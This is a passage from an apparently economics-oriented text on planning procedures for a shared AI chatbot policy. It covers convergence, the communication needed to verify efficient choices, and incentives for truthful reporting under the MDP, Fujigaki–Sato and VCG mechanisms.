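This kind of mismatch matters less in a large market. *Indivisibilities in investment and the role of a capacity market* proves that the gap between supply and demand can stay within a limit that doesn't grow with the number of buyers and sellers, so it becomes small relative to the market. A shared policy doesn't benefit from size like this, because everyone gets the same setting. If a thousand hospitals had the same two-peaked values, the sum of their values would have the same two peaks.

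Convergence results can also be weaker when a procedure handles several decisions at once. Green and Laffont proved that their procedure converges for one public good but found mixed results in more general cases.

### What remains after a few rounds

A center will often run out of time or patience before the rounds converge. In the pharmacist example with a step of 0.2, the first round closes 60% of the gap and delivers 84% of the possible gain. After two rounds, 84% of the gap is closed and 97% of the gain is delivered. The missing gain is proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so the last adjustments add little. A center that stops early also has a single level that the principals have already paid for, and nobody is worse off than at the start if the step was small enough for every share.

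If price adjustment stops early, no one has traded yet, so people still have what they had before and are no better or worse off, even if the prices were nearly right.

Of the two substitutes for money, Hylland and Zeckhauser's points always give a common policy, but some people may prefer the original one. The other, the search for an acceptable lottery, may leave only a candidate that someone has rejected, in which case the center would have to keep the existing policy.

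The MDP procedure has a clear advantage for a center with a deadline if money is available and marginal values fall steadily. If values have two peaks, more rounds may only bring the procedure closer to the wrong peak.

### Signs of trouble

If the level swings back and forth, the center should first halve the step. If the swings also halve, the likely cause is an abrupt change in people's marginal values, and continuing to shrink the step will make the swings die out. The center can also limit how far one round moves the proposal. Naimzada and Sordi (2016), in *On controlling chaos in a discrete tâtonnement process*, showed that an S-shaped rule, which flattens out when excess demand is large, can control even chaotic price movements. If several prices keep cycling despite smaller steps, as in Scarf's example, the center needs a look-ahead rule or a procedure that makes people better off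 in every round.

A policy that depends on where the rounds began is harder to interpret. The center can test for this by running the rounds from several starting points without putting any of the results into effect. It should compare only the policies, since the payments are supposed to vary with the starting point. If the policies differ, it can ask each principal what the whole move from one to the other is worth to them. In the dosing example, the answers would show the €10,800 gain that the marginal values at 2 don't show. Different policies don't always mean the procedure has failed, because people's marginal values may depend on how much money they have.

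Very small changes between rounds can be mistaken for agreement, so the center should use the remaining gap, not the size of the latest change, to decide when to stop. If the gap is still large, the step may have shrunk too fast or a setting's units may be too fine, and a larger step will help. Principals who shade their answers can also slow the rounds, and changing the step won't fix that. For prices, *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (2026) shows that changing each price by a percentage avoids the tiny steps that a fixed-amount rule may need to keep prices above zero.

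## Counting how much people must communicate

With a well-chosen step size, the pharmacist center came close to the best level after three rounds, in which it collected nine numbers. A better procedure might need fewer. Economists and computer scientists have worked out the least that people must communicate under any procedure, including ones nobody has designed yet. Most of these limits hold even if everyone is honest.

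### Finding an answer and verifying it

Suppose someone who already knew Ana's and Ben's values announced a price of €6 an hour for the car, with eight hours for Ana and two for Ben. Ana and Ben could each confirm that they want exactly that many hours at that price. Their answers would prove that the division is the best one, and they wouldn't have to reveal anything else. The price rule needed several rounds just to get near the same result.

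In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) describe the announcer as an all-knowing oracle who has to convince an ignorant outsider. The oracle sends a message, and each person accepts or rejects it based only on their own preferences. Verifying an answer takes only this message, while finding one without an oracle takes all the messages people must send to reach it.

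Finding an outcome can't take less communication than verifying it, because the oracle could read out the record of a successful exchange and ask each person to confirm their own part. Any lower limit on the communication needed for verification therefore applies to every procedure. When a planning procedure stops, its last proposal serves the same purpose as the oracle's message, since everyone accepts it.

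The *message space* is the set of messages the oracle might need to send, and its *dimension* is how many separate numbers it takes to specify one of them. In the car example, the dimension is two because the price and Ana's hours are enough to specify a message, since Ben gets whatever hours are left.

This count would be meaningless if people could pack two numbers into one. For example, they could weave the digits of 6.9 and 9.9 into 69.99. But an error of 0.01 would turn that into 70.00, which unpacks as 7.0 and 0.0. Mount and Reiter exclude such codes by requiring messages to vary continuously with preferences. Nisan and Segal instead treat two messages as close only if the preferences behind them are close.

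Finding an answer can take far more communication than verifying one. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, notes that the gap can be exponential but no worse, because the center can find an answer by asking each person about every possible message in turn. If a 20-bit message is enough to verify an answer for three people, the center can find one with at most about three million yes-or-no replies.

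### Where prices are enough

Hurwicz and, separately, Mount and Reiter proved that competitive prices are the most economical way to verify a Pareto optimum in an exchange economy where people prefer mixtures to extremes. With N people and L goods, the message needs

(L − 1) + (N − 1) × (L − 1) = N × (L − 1)

numbers. The first term counts the prices, leaving out the numeraire. The second counts the amounts that all but one of the people receive. Each person's budget determines how much of the numeraire they get, and the last person gets the remainder of everything.

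The formula gives two for the example with Ana, Ben, car hours and money, and six for the three people trading bread, butter and jam. A complete description of their preferences could take infinitely many numbers, because a utility function can have any of infinitely many shapes.

To see why fewer numbers won't do, Segal considers people who each spend fixed fractions of their budget on each good. It takes L − 1 fractions to describe one such person, and N × (L − 1) to describe the group. No two different groups of this kind can share the same prices and amounts, so every group needs its own message. (The theorem excludes giving everything to one person, which is also a Pareto optimum and requires no communication.)

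Planned economies can work with equally little communication. In *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, Chander (1983) studied a process based on the economist Fred Taylor's ideas for socialist planning and proved that no comparable process that reaches Pareto optima has a smaller message space.

Economists later extended the price theorem to public goods, using Lindahl's personal prices. In the pharmacist example, the oracle could announce the hours of checking and each institution's personal price. This takes only three numbers, the hours and two of the prices, because the third price is the hourly cost minus the other two.

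These results fail when returns increase. Xavier Calsamiglia proved in 1977 that no message made up of finitely many numbers can then guarantee efficiency. In his model, two people divide a single good, and one of them values each extra unit more than the last. As with the two-peaked dosing policy, marginal values near the proposed division no longer show what distant divisions are worth, so the message must include separate information to rule out those divisions.

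Tian (2004), in *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms*, found a partial way around this. If prices equal marginal costs and the center also makes transfers, a finite message can describe every Pareto optimum. But people might also accept inefficient outcomes, so their acceptance doesn't prove efficiency.

Accepting a small loss helps more. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and neither values the whole amount at more than €100. Finding the exact best division can require them to communicate 100 numbers, one for each possible amount. Instead, each could round their values to the nearest 50 cents and list the amounts of time at which the rounded value goes up. The two lists take fewer than 2,700 bits, about as much as 340 typed characters, and the resulting division is within €1 of the best. With 1,000 hours, the lists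 would grow only to about 4,000 bits. Nisan and Segal use this kind of rounding to show that Calsamiglia's problem, which cannot be solved exactly with a finite message, is fairly easy to solve approximately.

### A price for every package

Nisan and Segal's main theorem covers any choice among a list of options when people can compensate one another with money, and it doesn't require diminishing returns or divisible goods. They proved that any exchange of messages that finds the option with the highest total value must also reveal enough information to construct *supporting prices*.

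These prices can differ from person to person, and each person has one for every option. If uᵢ(k) is person i's value for option k and pᵢ(k) is that person's price for it, the prices support k if, for every other option k′,

uᵢ(k) − pᵢ(k) ≥ uᵢ(k′) − pᵢ(k′) for every person i,

p₁(k) + … + pₙ(k) ≥ p₁(k′) + … + pₙ(k′).

The first line means that everyone prefers k at their own prices, and the second means that no other option would bring in more money. Adding all the inequalities cancels the prices and shows that k has the highest total value, so supporting prices are enough to prove that it does.

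To see why they are also necessary, suppose the center has learned from a message that k is the best option for Ana and Ben together. The center usually still doesn't know their exact values. Suppose that, across all the values for which Ana would accept the message, she could gain at most €3 from moving to k′, and that across all those for which Ben would accept it, he would lose at least €4. If Ana's price for k′ is €3, Ben's is −€4, and both their prices for k are zero, then neither would prefer k′ to k. The prices for k′ also add up to less than zero, so these prices support k.

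If Ben might lose only €2, the message would not have been proof. Ana and Ben each accept it without knowing the other's values, so both could accept it when Ana would gain €3 and Ben would lose €2, even though together they would be better off with k′.

The number of prices becomes a problem when people divide items that they value in combination. L items can form 2^L − 1 non-empty packages, and Nisan and Segal proved that a message must contain at least that many numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a tent and a stove. Ana values the tent at €2, the stove at €3 and the pair at €9. Ben values the tent at €6, the stove at €7 and the pair at €9. Every division is then worth €9 in total.

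Suppose a second Ana values the tent at €1.50, and a second Ben, who mirrors her, values the stove at €7.50. If one message worked for both pairs, the first Ana and second Ben would also accept it, as would the second Ana and first Ben. But giving Ana the tent and Ben the stove is the only best division for the first mixed pair, worth €9.50 to them. It is worth €8.50 to the other mixed pair, who could get €9 by giving everything to one person, so no message can be right for both. Every possible list of values for Ana therefore needs its own message, and the message space must have as many dimensions as her list.

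Stating a value for every combination of ten items takes 1,023 numbers, and 30 items take 1,073,741,823. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help. With two people, giving everything to whoever values the whole collection more guarantees at least half the highest possible total value. Nisan and Segal calculate that guaranteeing any more than half with 40 items could take 16 gigabytes of messages, or 164 years of continuous typing.

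Assumptions about people's values can reduce how many numbers they must send, but the assumptions have to be strong. If the items are gross substitutes, one price per item is enough. If each item merely adds less to a person's value the more other items they have, finding the exact answer for 30 items can still take more than 155 million numbers. But the center can then go through the items in order and give each one to whoever says it would add the most value to what they already have. With two people, this takes 60 numbers and guarantees at least half the highest possible total value.

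A successful exchange always reveals supporting prices, but quoting prices isn't always a good way to find them. Segal describes an allocation problem that people can solve by communicating a number of bits proportional to the number of items. The same problem takes exponentially many questions if the center can only quote prices and ask people what they would choose.

### Policies made of yes-or-no clauses

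A chatbot policy with L yes-or-no clauses has 2^L possible versions, so it raises the same difficulty. The hospital might want the chatbot to state maximum doses only if the chatbot also asks about other medicines, and might care less about both if every answer included a link to a pharmacist. When clauses interact like this, knowing the value of each clause separately isn't enough to work out the value of the whole policy.

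Segal's survey gives the count for a shared decision. If N people choose among K options and can pay one another, verifying the best option takes

(N − 1) × (K − 1)

numbers. For two principals and L clauses this is 2^L − 1, the same as for dividing L items. The hospital, care home and clinic would need 2,046 numbers for ten clauses and more than two billion for 30. No exchange can do better than having all but one of them report their values for every version and letting the last one choose.

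If the clauses are separable, each principal needs to report only one value per clause, and the center adopts every clause whose values add up to more than its cost. In the intermediate case, where clauses interact only in pairs, each principal reports a value for every clause and an adjustment for every pair.

| Clauses | Numbers per principal if separable | If they interact in pairs | If they interact freely |
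|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 |

How a developer divides a policy into clauses therefore matters a great deal. Combining clauses that strongly affect one another into a single question with three or four answers can make the remaining questions nearly separable. Treating clauses as separable when they aren't reduces the number of questions but risks choosing the wrong policy.

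The MDP procedure requires only one number per setting in each round because it compares the current policy only with nearby ones. This is consistent with the theorem because the procedure can miss the best policy. When clauses interact, it can stop at a policy that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. However the questions are designed, a center can't guarantee the best policy with few questions when 30 clauses might interact in any way.

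### Goals other than the highest total

Many decisions about AI don't involve money, and the highest total value isn't the only possible goal. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends the theorem to such cases by replacing prices with *budget sets*. A budget set is a list of options offered to one person, who confirms that the proposed option is at least as good as everything on the list.

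Suppose the hospital and the clinic are considering a new policy, and the alternatives are the current policy, a stricter one and a more lenient one. The center puts the current policy on both lists, the stricter one on the clinic's and the more lenient one on the hospital's. If both accept the new policy, neither is worse off than before. The clinic doesn't prefer the stricter policy and the hospital doesn't prefer the more lenient one, so switching to either wouldn't make both better off. The center learns nothing about how the hospital ranks the stricter policy.

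Budget sets can verify a rule if any option it selects stays selected whenever that option keeps its place or rises in everyone's ranking. Segal proved that under a stricter version of this condition, every successful exchange of messages must reveal suitable budget sets. Pareto efficiency, approximate efficiency and freedom from envy all meet the stricter condition.

Some of these goals require little communication. Segal considers matching workers with firms so that no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. With ten firms and 20 workers, a standard procedure needs at most about 4,600 bits, provided the firms treat workers as substitutes. By comparison, a single firm would need about 20 million bits to rank every possible group of workers. But choosing among policies with ten interacting clauses still requires the center to assign more than a thousand alternatives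 to somebody's list.

Dividing gains equally is outside this class. In an example from Segal's survey, an object goes to whoever values it more, and the winner pays the loser half of that value. A winner who values the object at €80 should pay €40, and one who values it at €100 should pay €50. But the second winner would also accept a price of €40, so we can't tell from acceptance whether the payment is right. The MDP procedure with equal shares can divide gains equally because it uses people's reports all along the path. The final marginal values alone wouldn't be enough.

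### What honesty adds

When people might lie, the center needs extra information to set payments that make honesty worthwhile. *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) illustrates this with one object and two people. Ana could state her value for the object, and Ben could then say only whether his is higher. This takes little communication to find who values the object more. But if Ana has to pay what she reported, she will report less than her true value. To make honesty her best choice, the center would have to charge her roughly Ben's value, which he never stated.

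Fadel and Segal proved that if honest people can reach a decision with b bits, selfish people need at most 2^b − 1 bits, as long as some system of payments could make them honest. Everyone can write down in advance how they would reply to each possible question, and the center can work out suitable payments from these plans. But this limit is very high, at more than a billion bits for a 30-bit exchange.

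In some cases the increase really is exponential. Fadel and Segal describe a manager with a private goal and an expert who knows how to achieve different goals but has preferences of her own. If the manager announces the goal, the expert can reply briefly, but she can also steer the manager towards the result she prefers. Keeping the goal secret removes the expert's reason to lie, but then she has to describe almost everything she knows.

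In this example, honesty only has to be the expert's best choice on average, given her beliefs about the manager. Fadel and Segal left open whether the increase could be as large under a stricter standard, called *ex post* incentive compatibility. This standard requires honesty to be best for each person whatever the others' preferences, as long as the others are honest. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) and *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (Dobzinski and Ron, 2021) independently showed that it can.

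In Rubinstein and colleagues' example, Bob has a secret string of n zeros and ones. Alice's preferences determine one position i in the string, and the outcome is either i or i + 1, depending on her preferences and Bob's digit at that position. If n is 1,000, Alice can describe her preferences in 12 bits and Bob can name the outcome in 10 bits.

But to keep Alice honest, the prices of outcomes i and i + 1 must differ by about 2^i if Bob's i-th digit is 1 and by almost nothing if it is 0. The difference between the prices of the first and last outcomes, written in binary, therefore gives Bob's entire string. At least one of those two prices must have so many possible values that stating it takes 500 bits or more.

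Rubinstein and colleagues also found a second exponential gap. It appears when honesty has to be best even if the other people behave irrationally.

These examples are artificial, and choosing the option with the highest total value often takes much less communication. After the exchange, the center can ask each person what the result is worth to them and pay everyone the sum of the others' answers, so that everyone wants the highest total. Fadel and Segal found that this adds few bits of communication, but Dobzinski and Ron constructed an auction in which even efficient payments take exponentially more communication than the allocation.

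The payments are also expensive. In the pharmacist example, the center would have to add €27,000 a year, twice the total gain. Nisan and Segal note that the center can recover money through participation fees, but to calculate the fees it may have to repeat the exchange once for each person, leaving that person out.

Random payments can also reduce communication. Dobzinski and Ron showed that for many kinds of preferences, the extra communication stays moderate if honesty only has to be each person's best strategy on average over the center's random draws. This requires people to care only about their average payment, which is a strong assumption if a single payment could be very large.

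### What predictions can save

A center that already knows something about people's preferences may not have to ask much. Suppose a developer is considering a feature for 1,000 users that costs €499.50. Each user independently has a 60% chance of valuing it at €1, and otherwise doesn't value it at all. The feature is worth adding if at least 500 users want it. The chance that fewer do is less than one in 100 million, so the developer can add it without asking anyone.

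To prove that adding the feature is right, the developer would have to identify 500 users who would each pay €1. Segal calculates that a set of messages that succeeded even half the time would need about 370 bits. Segal calls it coercion to skip this proof and rely on a prediction, because the center acts without anyone's agreement. The shortcut also depends on the prediction being accurate. If the true chance that a user would pay were 45%, the developer would almost certainly be wrong to add the feature, and would receive no answers revealing the mistake.

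A language model that predicts people's preferences can reduce the number of questions they must answer in the same way, including by answering as a person's proxy. But even perfect predictions wouldn't remove the minimum amount of communication needed to verify a choice. Nisan and Segal's oracle knows everyone's values and still needs more than a billion numbers to prove that a division of 30 items is the best one. A model with perfect predictions could choose the best policy without asking anyone, but the principals would have to accept the choice without proof.

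Nisan and Segal also proved that for some probability distributions over people's values, doing better on average than giving everything to one person takes exponentially many bits. They don't claim these distributions are realistic, so how much communication can be saved in practice depends on how regular people's preferences are.

Predictions are safer when the center uses them to choose its questions but still relies on people's answers for proof. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies how few questions can establish the winner of a vote. The center repeatedly picks a voter and asks for their next favourite among m options. Most voting rules require complete rankings in the worst case, so Shah and Yu compare the number of questions asked with the smallest number that would have been enough in hindsight.

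If the option with the most first places wins, asking every voter for their favourite takes at most twice the minimum communication. The center must hear from at least half the voters, because otherwise the rest might all favour another option. With m options, the *Borda count* gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on. Shah and Yu found a method for this rule that takes at most 20√m times the minimum when there are at least five options. Asking for complete rankings never takes more than m times the minimum, so their guarantee is an improvement only when there are more than 400 options.

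Other rules always select an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, if there is one. For these rules, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to m under any method. In Shah and Yu's example, almost half the voters give the same answers until near the bottom of their rankings, where two of them reverse the order of the last two options and so decide the result. If the center knew who those two were, it would question only them in depth, but since it doesn't, it may have to question nearly all of this group.

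Finding the winner was much easier with real votes. Shah and Yu tested a simpler method on at least 7,000 sets of real rankings for each voting rule. All voters give their first choice, then their second, and so on, but each voter stops after ranking every option that could still win. The median number of questions was typically about twice the minimum, with no clear increase as the number of options grew.

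Shah and Yu's comparison with hindsight shows how much communication a model could save by predicting the rankings, though they didn't use one. If a model correctly predicted which two voters would decide the result, the center could question them first. If the prediction was wrong, the center would ask more questions than necessary but still find the right winner, because it stops only when the voters' own answers have settled the result.

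## Making truthful answers worthwhile

A center that stops once people's answers settle the result relies on those answers being true. In the house, Ben could cut his payment for the fifth hour from €2 to €1.50 by understating what it was worth to him. People have the same opportunity under the MDP procedure, but whether they gain by taking it depends on what they know about one another and how many rounds ahead they look.

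### What honesty earns in one round

Suppose principal i's true marginal value is πᵢ and the report is rᵢ. Let G be the gap between the sum of the reports and the marginal cost. In continuous time the level changes at the rate G, and principal i gains at the rate

(πᵢ − rᵢ) × G + δᵢ × G².

The first term is the gain or loss from lying, and the second is the principal's share of the surplus. An honest principal gets only the second term, which can't be negative. A principal who understates how much they value an increase pays less while the level rises, but gets too little compensation if it falls.

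In the pharmacist example, once the procedure has settled at three hours, another hour is worth €5,000 to the hospital, €3,000 to the care home and €1,000 to the clinic, which together equal the cost. If the hospital now claims €3,000, the total falls €2,000 short and the center starts cutting hours. For each hour cut, the hospital receives the €3,000 it claimed plus a third of the €2,000 shortfall, or about €3,670, but loses checking worth €5,000 to it.

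In the worst case, a principal who misstates a value by e loses money at the rate e² ÷ 4δᵢ, whereas an honest principal never loses any. Honesty is therefore a *maximin* strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. Laffont and Maskin credit Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin with proving this both for a single moment and for the whole procedure. An honest principal's utility never falls, so the worst that can happen is that the procedure stops where it is.

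This gives a cautious person a good reason to be honest, but someone who can guess what the others will report can usually do better than by being honest.

### When everyone shades their reports

At the start of the pharmacist example, the true values are 8, 6 and 4 (in thousands of euros) and the cost is 9. If the care home and clinic are honest, the hospital's best report is 5.75. With a step size of 0.2, and with gains measured at the round's starting marginal values, that report raises the hospital's gain from €5,400 to about €6,080. The other two get about €3,040 each instead of €5,400.

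The best report follows from the formula above. Lowering a report by a small amount also lowers G by that amount. The first term then rises by G − (πᵢ − rᵢ) for each unit of the reduction, and the second falls by 2δᵢ × G. These effects balance when

πᵢ − rᵢ = (1 − 2δᵢ) × G.

Principals therefore understate when their share is below one half and overstate when it is above. With two principals and equal shares, both do best by answering truthfully. With three or more, the shares can't all be one half, so at least one principal has a reason to lie.

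Roberts (1979), in *Incentives in Planning Procedures for the Provision of Public Goods*, worked out what happens when everybody reports this way. Because the shares add up to one, the n principals together shade their reports by (n − 2) × G. The true gap is the reported gap plus this shading, so

reported gap = true gap ÷ (n − 1).

In the example, the reported gap is 4.5 instead of 9. Each principal shades by a third of 4.5, which gives reports of 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5. These reports form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain in the current round by changing only their own report.

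The reported gap reaches zero only when the true gap does, so the procedure still ends at a Pareto optimum. But it moves at 1/(n − 1) of the truthful speed, which is half with three principals and 1/999 with a thousand. The center could take larger steps to make up for this, but it would then overshoot if people were honest.

Shading also undoes the center's choice of shares. In equilibrium, principal i gains at the rate (1 − δᵢ) × G², and everyone together gains at the rate (n − 1) × G². If a euro is worth the same to a person however many they have, principal i ends up with (1 − δᵢ) ÷ (n − 1) of the total surplus. A larger official share δᵢ therefore leads to a smaller actual share.

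Suppose the center gives the clinic a share of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. With honest reports, the clinic would gain €10,800 of the €13,500 and the others €1,350 each. When all three report strategically, the clinic gains €1,350 and the others €6,075 each, because the clinic overstates its values to speed up the change and pays for doing so. Champsaur's neutrality theorem assumes truthful reports, but in this equilibrium none of the three principals can get more than half the surplus.

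People also might not reach the equilibrium. Laffont and Maskin point out that they would have to know one another's preferences or find the equilibrium by repeated adjustment. Green and Laffont note that it is unstable when people play in separate rounds. A short calculation shows how stability depends on the number of principals, n. Suppose the level stays fixed, the shares are equal, and everyone repeatedly gives the best reply to the others' last reports. Each repetition then multiplies the total's distance from equilibrium by −(n − 2)/2. With three principals the distance halves each time, with four it stays the same, and with five or more the reports swing more and more widely.

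If the center proposes a step of fixed size and asks what the whole step is worth, there are too many equilibria. Aulong, Figuières and Lifran (2005), in *Negotiation processes for the protection of biodiversity*, consider such a procedure for countries that pay a poorer one to protect habitats, and cite a proof that it has a continuum of equilibria. For instance, the first hour of checking costs €9,000 and is worth €7,500, €5,500 and €3,500 to the three institutions. Claims of €5,000, €3,000 and €1,000 just cover the cost, and so do three claims of €3,000. In both cases, no institution gains by changing its claim alone, because it would lose the hour by claiming less and pay more by claiming more. If the institutions aim for different combinations, their claims may fall short of the cost, and the center will then reject an hour that all three want.

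### Changing the speed to reward honesty

In 1981, the economists Fujigaki and Sato found that the center can remove the incentive to shade by making the shares equal and changing how fast the level moves. Sato (2009), in *Locally Strategy Proof Planning Procedures as Algorithms and Game Forms*, gives the rule as

rate of change of x = G × |G|ⁿ⁻²,

rate of payment by i = rᵢ × (rate of change of x) − (1/n) × G × (rate of change of x).

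With two principals, this is the MDP procedure with equal shares. With three, the level changes at a rate equal to the square of the gap, rising when the gap is positive and falling when it is negative.

Suppose the gap is positive and an honest principal considers understating their value by a tiny amount e. This would lower their price, saving them e times the speed. But total surplus accumulates at the rate Gⁿ, so shrinking the gap by e reduces that rate by n × e times the speed. The principal bears 1/n of that loss, which exactly cancels the saving. A larger lie would lose them more than it saves, whatever the others report. The procedure is therefore *locally truthful*, meaning that honesty is everyone's best answer if only the current round's gain counts.

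Suppose three people value another unit at 2, 3 and 5, and the unit costs 3. If all three are honest, the person who values it at 5 gains at a rate of 114.33. Claiming 1 instead would reduce that rate to 45, and claiming 7 would reduce it to 81. Under the MDP procedure with equal shares, however, the same person could raise their rate of gain from 16.33 to 18.38 by claiming 3.25.

The argument for this guarantee works only if everyone bears the same fraction of the lost surplus, so the shares must be equal and the procedure isn't neutral. A center that wants to favour the clinic has to change the starting point instead of the shares.

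The procedure is also slow near the end. The following calculation, which assumes that marginal values fall steadily, compares it with truthful MDP when both start at the same speed. If MDP closes the gap at a rate equal to the gap itself, it halves the gap in about 0.69 units of time. The Fujigaki–Sato procedure takes

(2ⁿ⁻² − 1) ÷ (n − 2)

units. That is 1 unit for three principals, 2.3 for five and about 102 for twelve. Each further halving takes 2ⁿ⁻² times as long as the one before, so with twelve principals the second takes more than 100,000 units.

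The center could raise the speed between rounds according to the size of the previous gap. Current answers can't affect that gap, so answering truthfully would still be best for anyone who considers only the current round. But each answer would then influence the speed of later rounds, which would give people who look further ahead another thing to manipulate.

### Which procedures are locally truthful

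Laffont and Maskin identified every smooth procedure that makes honesty the best answer in the current round. Give each principal a preset share of the marginal cost, and let θᵢ be the principal's report minus that share. Let Y be the rate at which the level changes, which depends on all the θ's. The procedure is locally truthful exactly when Y never falls as θᵢ rises and principal i receives, after paying the cost share, a transfer of

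Tᵢ = −∫ s × (∂Y/∂s) ds + hᵢ,

where the integral runs from 0 to θᵢ, s stands for principal i's report as it varies, and hᵢ depends only on the others' reports. Each small increase in a report that speeds up the change must therefore cost exactly what the principal says the extra speed is worth at that point. The principal can't influence anything else in the transfer.

The MDP transfer breaks this rule because it contains the term (2δᵢ − 1) × θᵢ × (the sum of the others' θ's). This term disappears for everyone only if every share δᵢ is one half, which requires exactly two principals.

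The characterization also explains the exponent in the Fujigaki–Sato rule. Suppose the speed is the gap raised to some power b. The transfers can add up to zero only if b is at most n − 1, and ensuring that nobody loses requires b to be at least n − 1, so b must equal n − 1. Laffont and Maskin found many other locally truthful procedures with more complicated speed rules, including some for three people in which Y isn't a power of the gap.

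With two principals, the center can have both honesty and a choice of how to divide the surplus. Laffont and Maskin show that the speed must then take the form

Y = A(θ₁) − A(−θ₂),

where A is any steadily rising curve. Draw the curve between −θ₂ and θ₁ and put a rectangle around it. The area of the rectangle is the surplus. Principal 1 gets the part below the curve and principal 2 the part above it. A straight line gives each of them half, as in MDP with equal shares. A curve that stays low and then shoots up gives nearly everything to principal 2. Champsaur and Jean-Charles Rochet used exponential curves of this kind to show that the two-person procedures are neutral as a group.

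### Coalitions and duplicate accounts

All these guarantees assume that people choose their reports independently. Laffont and Maskin proved that no smooth procedure whose stopping points are Pareto optimal can also make honest reporting the best strategy for every group that coordinates its reports.

The proof starts with two principals who pool their gains. Honesty is their best joint strategy only if a change in one partner's report alters the other's payment by exactly what the resulting change in speed is worth to that other partner. But the requirement that honesty be best for each partner individually already fixes how their payment varies with their own report. Both conditions can hold only if the speed doesn't depend on either partner's report. The same argument applies to every pair, so the speed can't depend on anyone's report and the procedure can't find a Pareto optimum.

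The theorem assumes that the partners tell each other the truth, which separate institutions might not do. Laffont and Maskin don't discuss duplicate accounts, but their argument applies to a principal who holds two, because that principal controls both reports, keeps both gains, and has no partner who might lie.

Suppose the hospital registers twice in the Fujigaki–Sato procedure. The center now counts four principals, so it gives each account a quarter of the surplus and sets the speed to the cube of the gap. The hospital receives half the surplus through its two accounts and does best in the first round by overstating its total value by €4,500. This raises the gap from 9 to 13.5 and makes the level rise more than three times as fast. The hospital pays more for each hour than if it had been honest, but the faster rise outweighs this and increases its current rate of gain by 69%.

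If the hospital kept overstating in the same proportion throughout the procedure, it would end up with a quarter of the total surplus instead of the half it would get if both accounts were honest. This strategy looks attractive only to a principal who ignores later rounds.

### People who look further ahead

Economists call the assumption that people consider only the current round *myopia*. They have defended it by arguing that each participant may expect every round to be the last, may have too little influence to affect the others' later answers, or may know too little about the others to predict them. It is still a strong assumption for a procedure that repeatedly asks the same people similar questions.

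The pharmacist example shows how much a participant can gain by misreporting. Suppose the care home and clinic are honest, the shares are equal, and the hospital understates its value in every report by an amount equal to the current reported gap. Its first report is €3,500 instead of €8,000. The procedure still approaches the three-hour outcome, but takes twice as long. The hospital pays €10,500 instead of €15,000 and gains €9,000 of the €13,500 surplus, twice what it would gain by reporting honestly.

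If the hospital shades by four times the reported gap, it gains €11,700, though the procedure takes five times as long. In general, shading by k times the gap gives principal i the fraction

(k + δᵢ) ÷ (k + 1)

of the surplus. A perfectly patient principal facing honest people could therefore take almost all of it. Roberts's solution limits shading only because a slower change reduces the gain in the current round.

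The Fujigaki–Sato procedure charges the same price per hour as MDP with equal shares, so the hospital would still get €9,000 or €11,700 by shading. It would have to wait longer, because halving the gap reduces the speed to a quarter under this procedure. The delay may deter shading only if the principal is impatient.

Price-guided procedures have the same weakness. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, give an example in which two people divide one unit of a good. Each person's cost is the square of their shortfall from a full unit. If both answer honestly, each gets half a unit at a price of 1, and each person's total cost, including payment, is 3/4. If one of them always asks for a third of a unit, the price settles at 2/3, and that person's total cost falls to 2/3. The request looks like an ordinary answer in every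 round, so the center can't tell it is false.

When everybody looks ahead, they limit what any one of them can take. Laffont and Maskin report that truth-telling can't be a Nash equilibrium of the whole procedure. They also cite a result by Champsaur and Guy Laroque for procedures that end at a date fixed in advance. As that date moves later, the equilibrium outcomes approach those of Lindahl's personal prices. The outcome is efficient in the limit, but the center's shares no longer influence the division.

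These results require people to know a lot about one another. In 1984, Michel Truchon also studied principals who care only about the final outcome, and added a threshold to the procedure to analyse their behaviour. Roberts (1983), in *Incentives, Information, and Iterative Planning*, dropped the assumptions that participants are myopic and have complete information. His participants begin with limited knowledge and learn about the others from their answers, as when residents decide step by step how to redecorate a shared entrance hall. An early answer therefore also shapes what the others expect. If someone reports a high value in the first round, the others may contribute less in the second, much as a Soviet factory that revealed spare capacity could expect a harder target.

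With the Fujigaki–Sato speed and equal shares, people who look only to the end of the current round do best to report the true marginal value they expect to have when the round ends. If the hospital expects the round to end at 1.8 hours, it reports €6,200 instead of €8,000. Reporting this value also protects people from the losses that large steps can cause, because they no longer pay for the whole step at its highest marginal value. The center still learns what it needs if people can predict where the round will end.

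### Paying for honesty all at once

A center can avoid the problem of later rounds by holding only one round. In the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each principal reports a value for every possible level. The center chooses the level whose total reported value exceeds its cost by the most. Each principal pays a preset share of the cost, plus any loss their report imposes on the others.

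Suppose the three institutions split the cost of checking equally, so each pays €9,000 a year for the three hours chosen. Without the hospital's report, the center would choose two hours, the best level for the other two institutions. The third hour makes them €1,000 a year worse off, so the hospital pays an extra €1,000. Without the clinic's report, the center would choose four hours, so the clinic pays an extra €1,000 for reducing this to three. The care home's report doesn't change the level, so it pays nothing extra.

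Each principal does best by reporting truthfully because the extra payment makes them bear the effect of their report on everyone else. The hospital could get four hours by exaggerating, but its payment would rise from €10,000 to €16,000 and its gain would fall from €9,500 to €8,000. This holds whatever the others report and, because there is only one round, even if the principals think ahead.

One drawback is that the center collects €29,000 for checking that costs €27,000 and can't simply refund the other €2,000, because people might change their reports to get a larger refund. Another is that the clinic pays €10,000 for checking that is worth only €7,500 to it.

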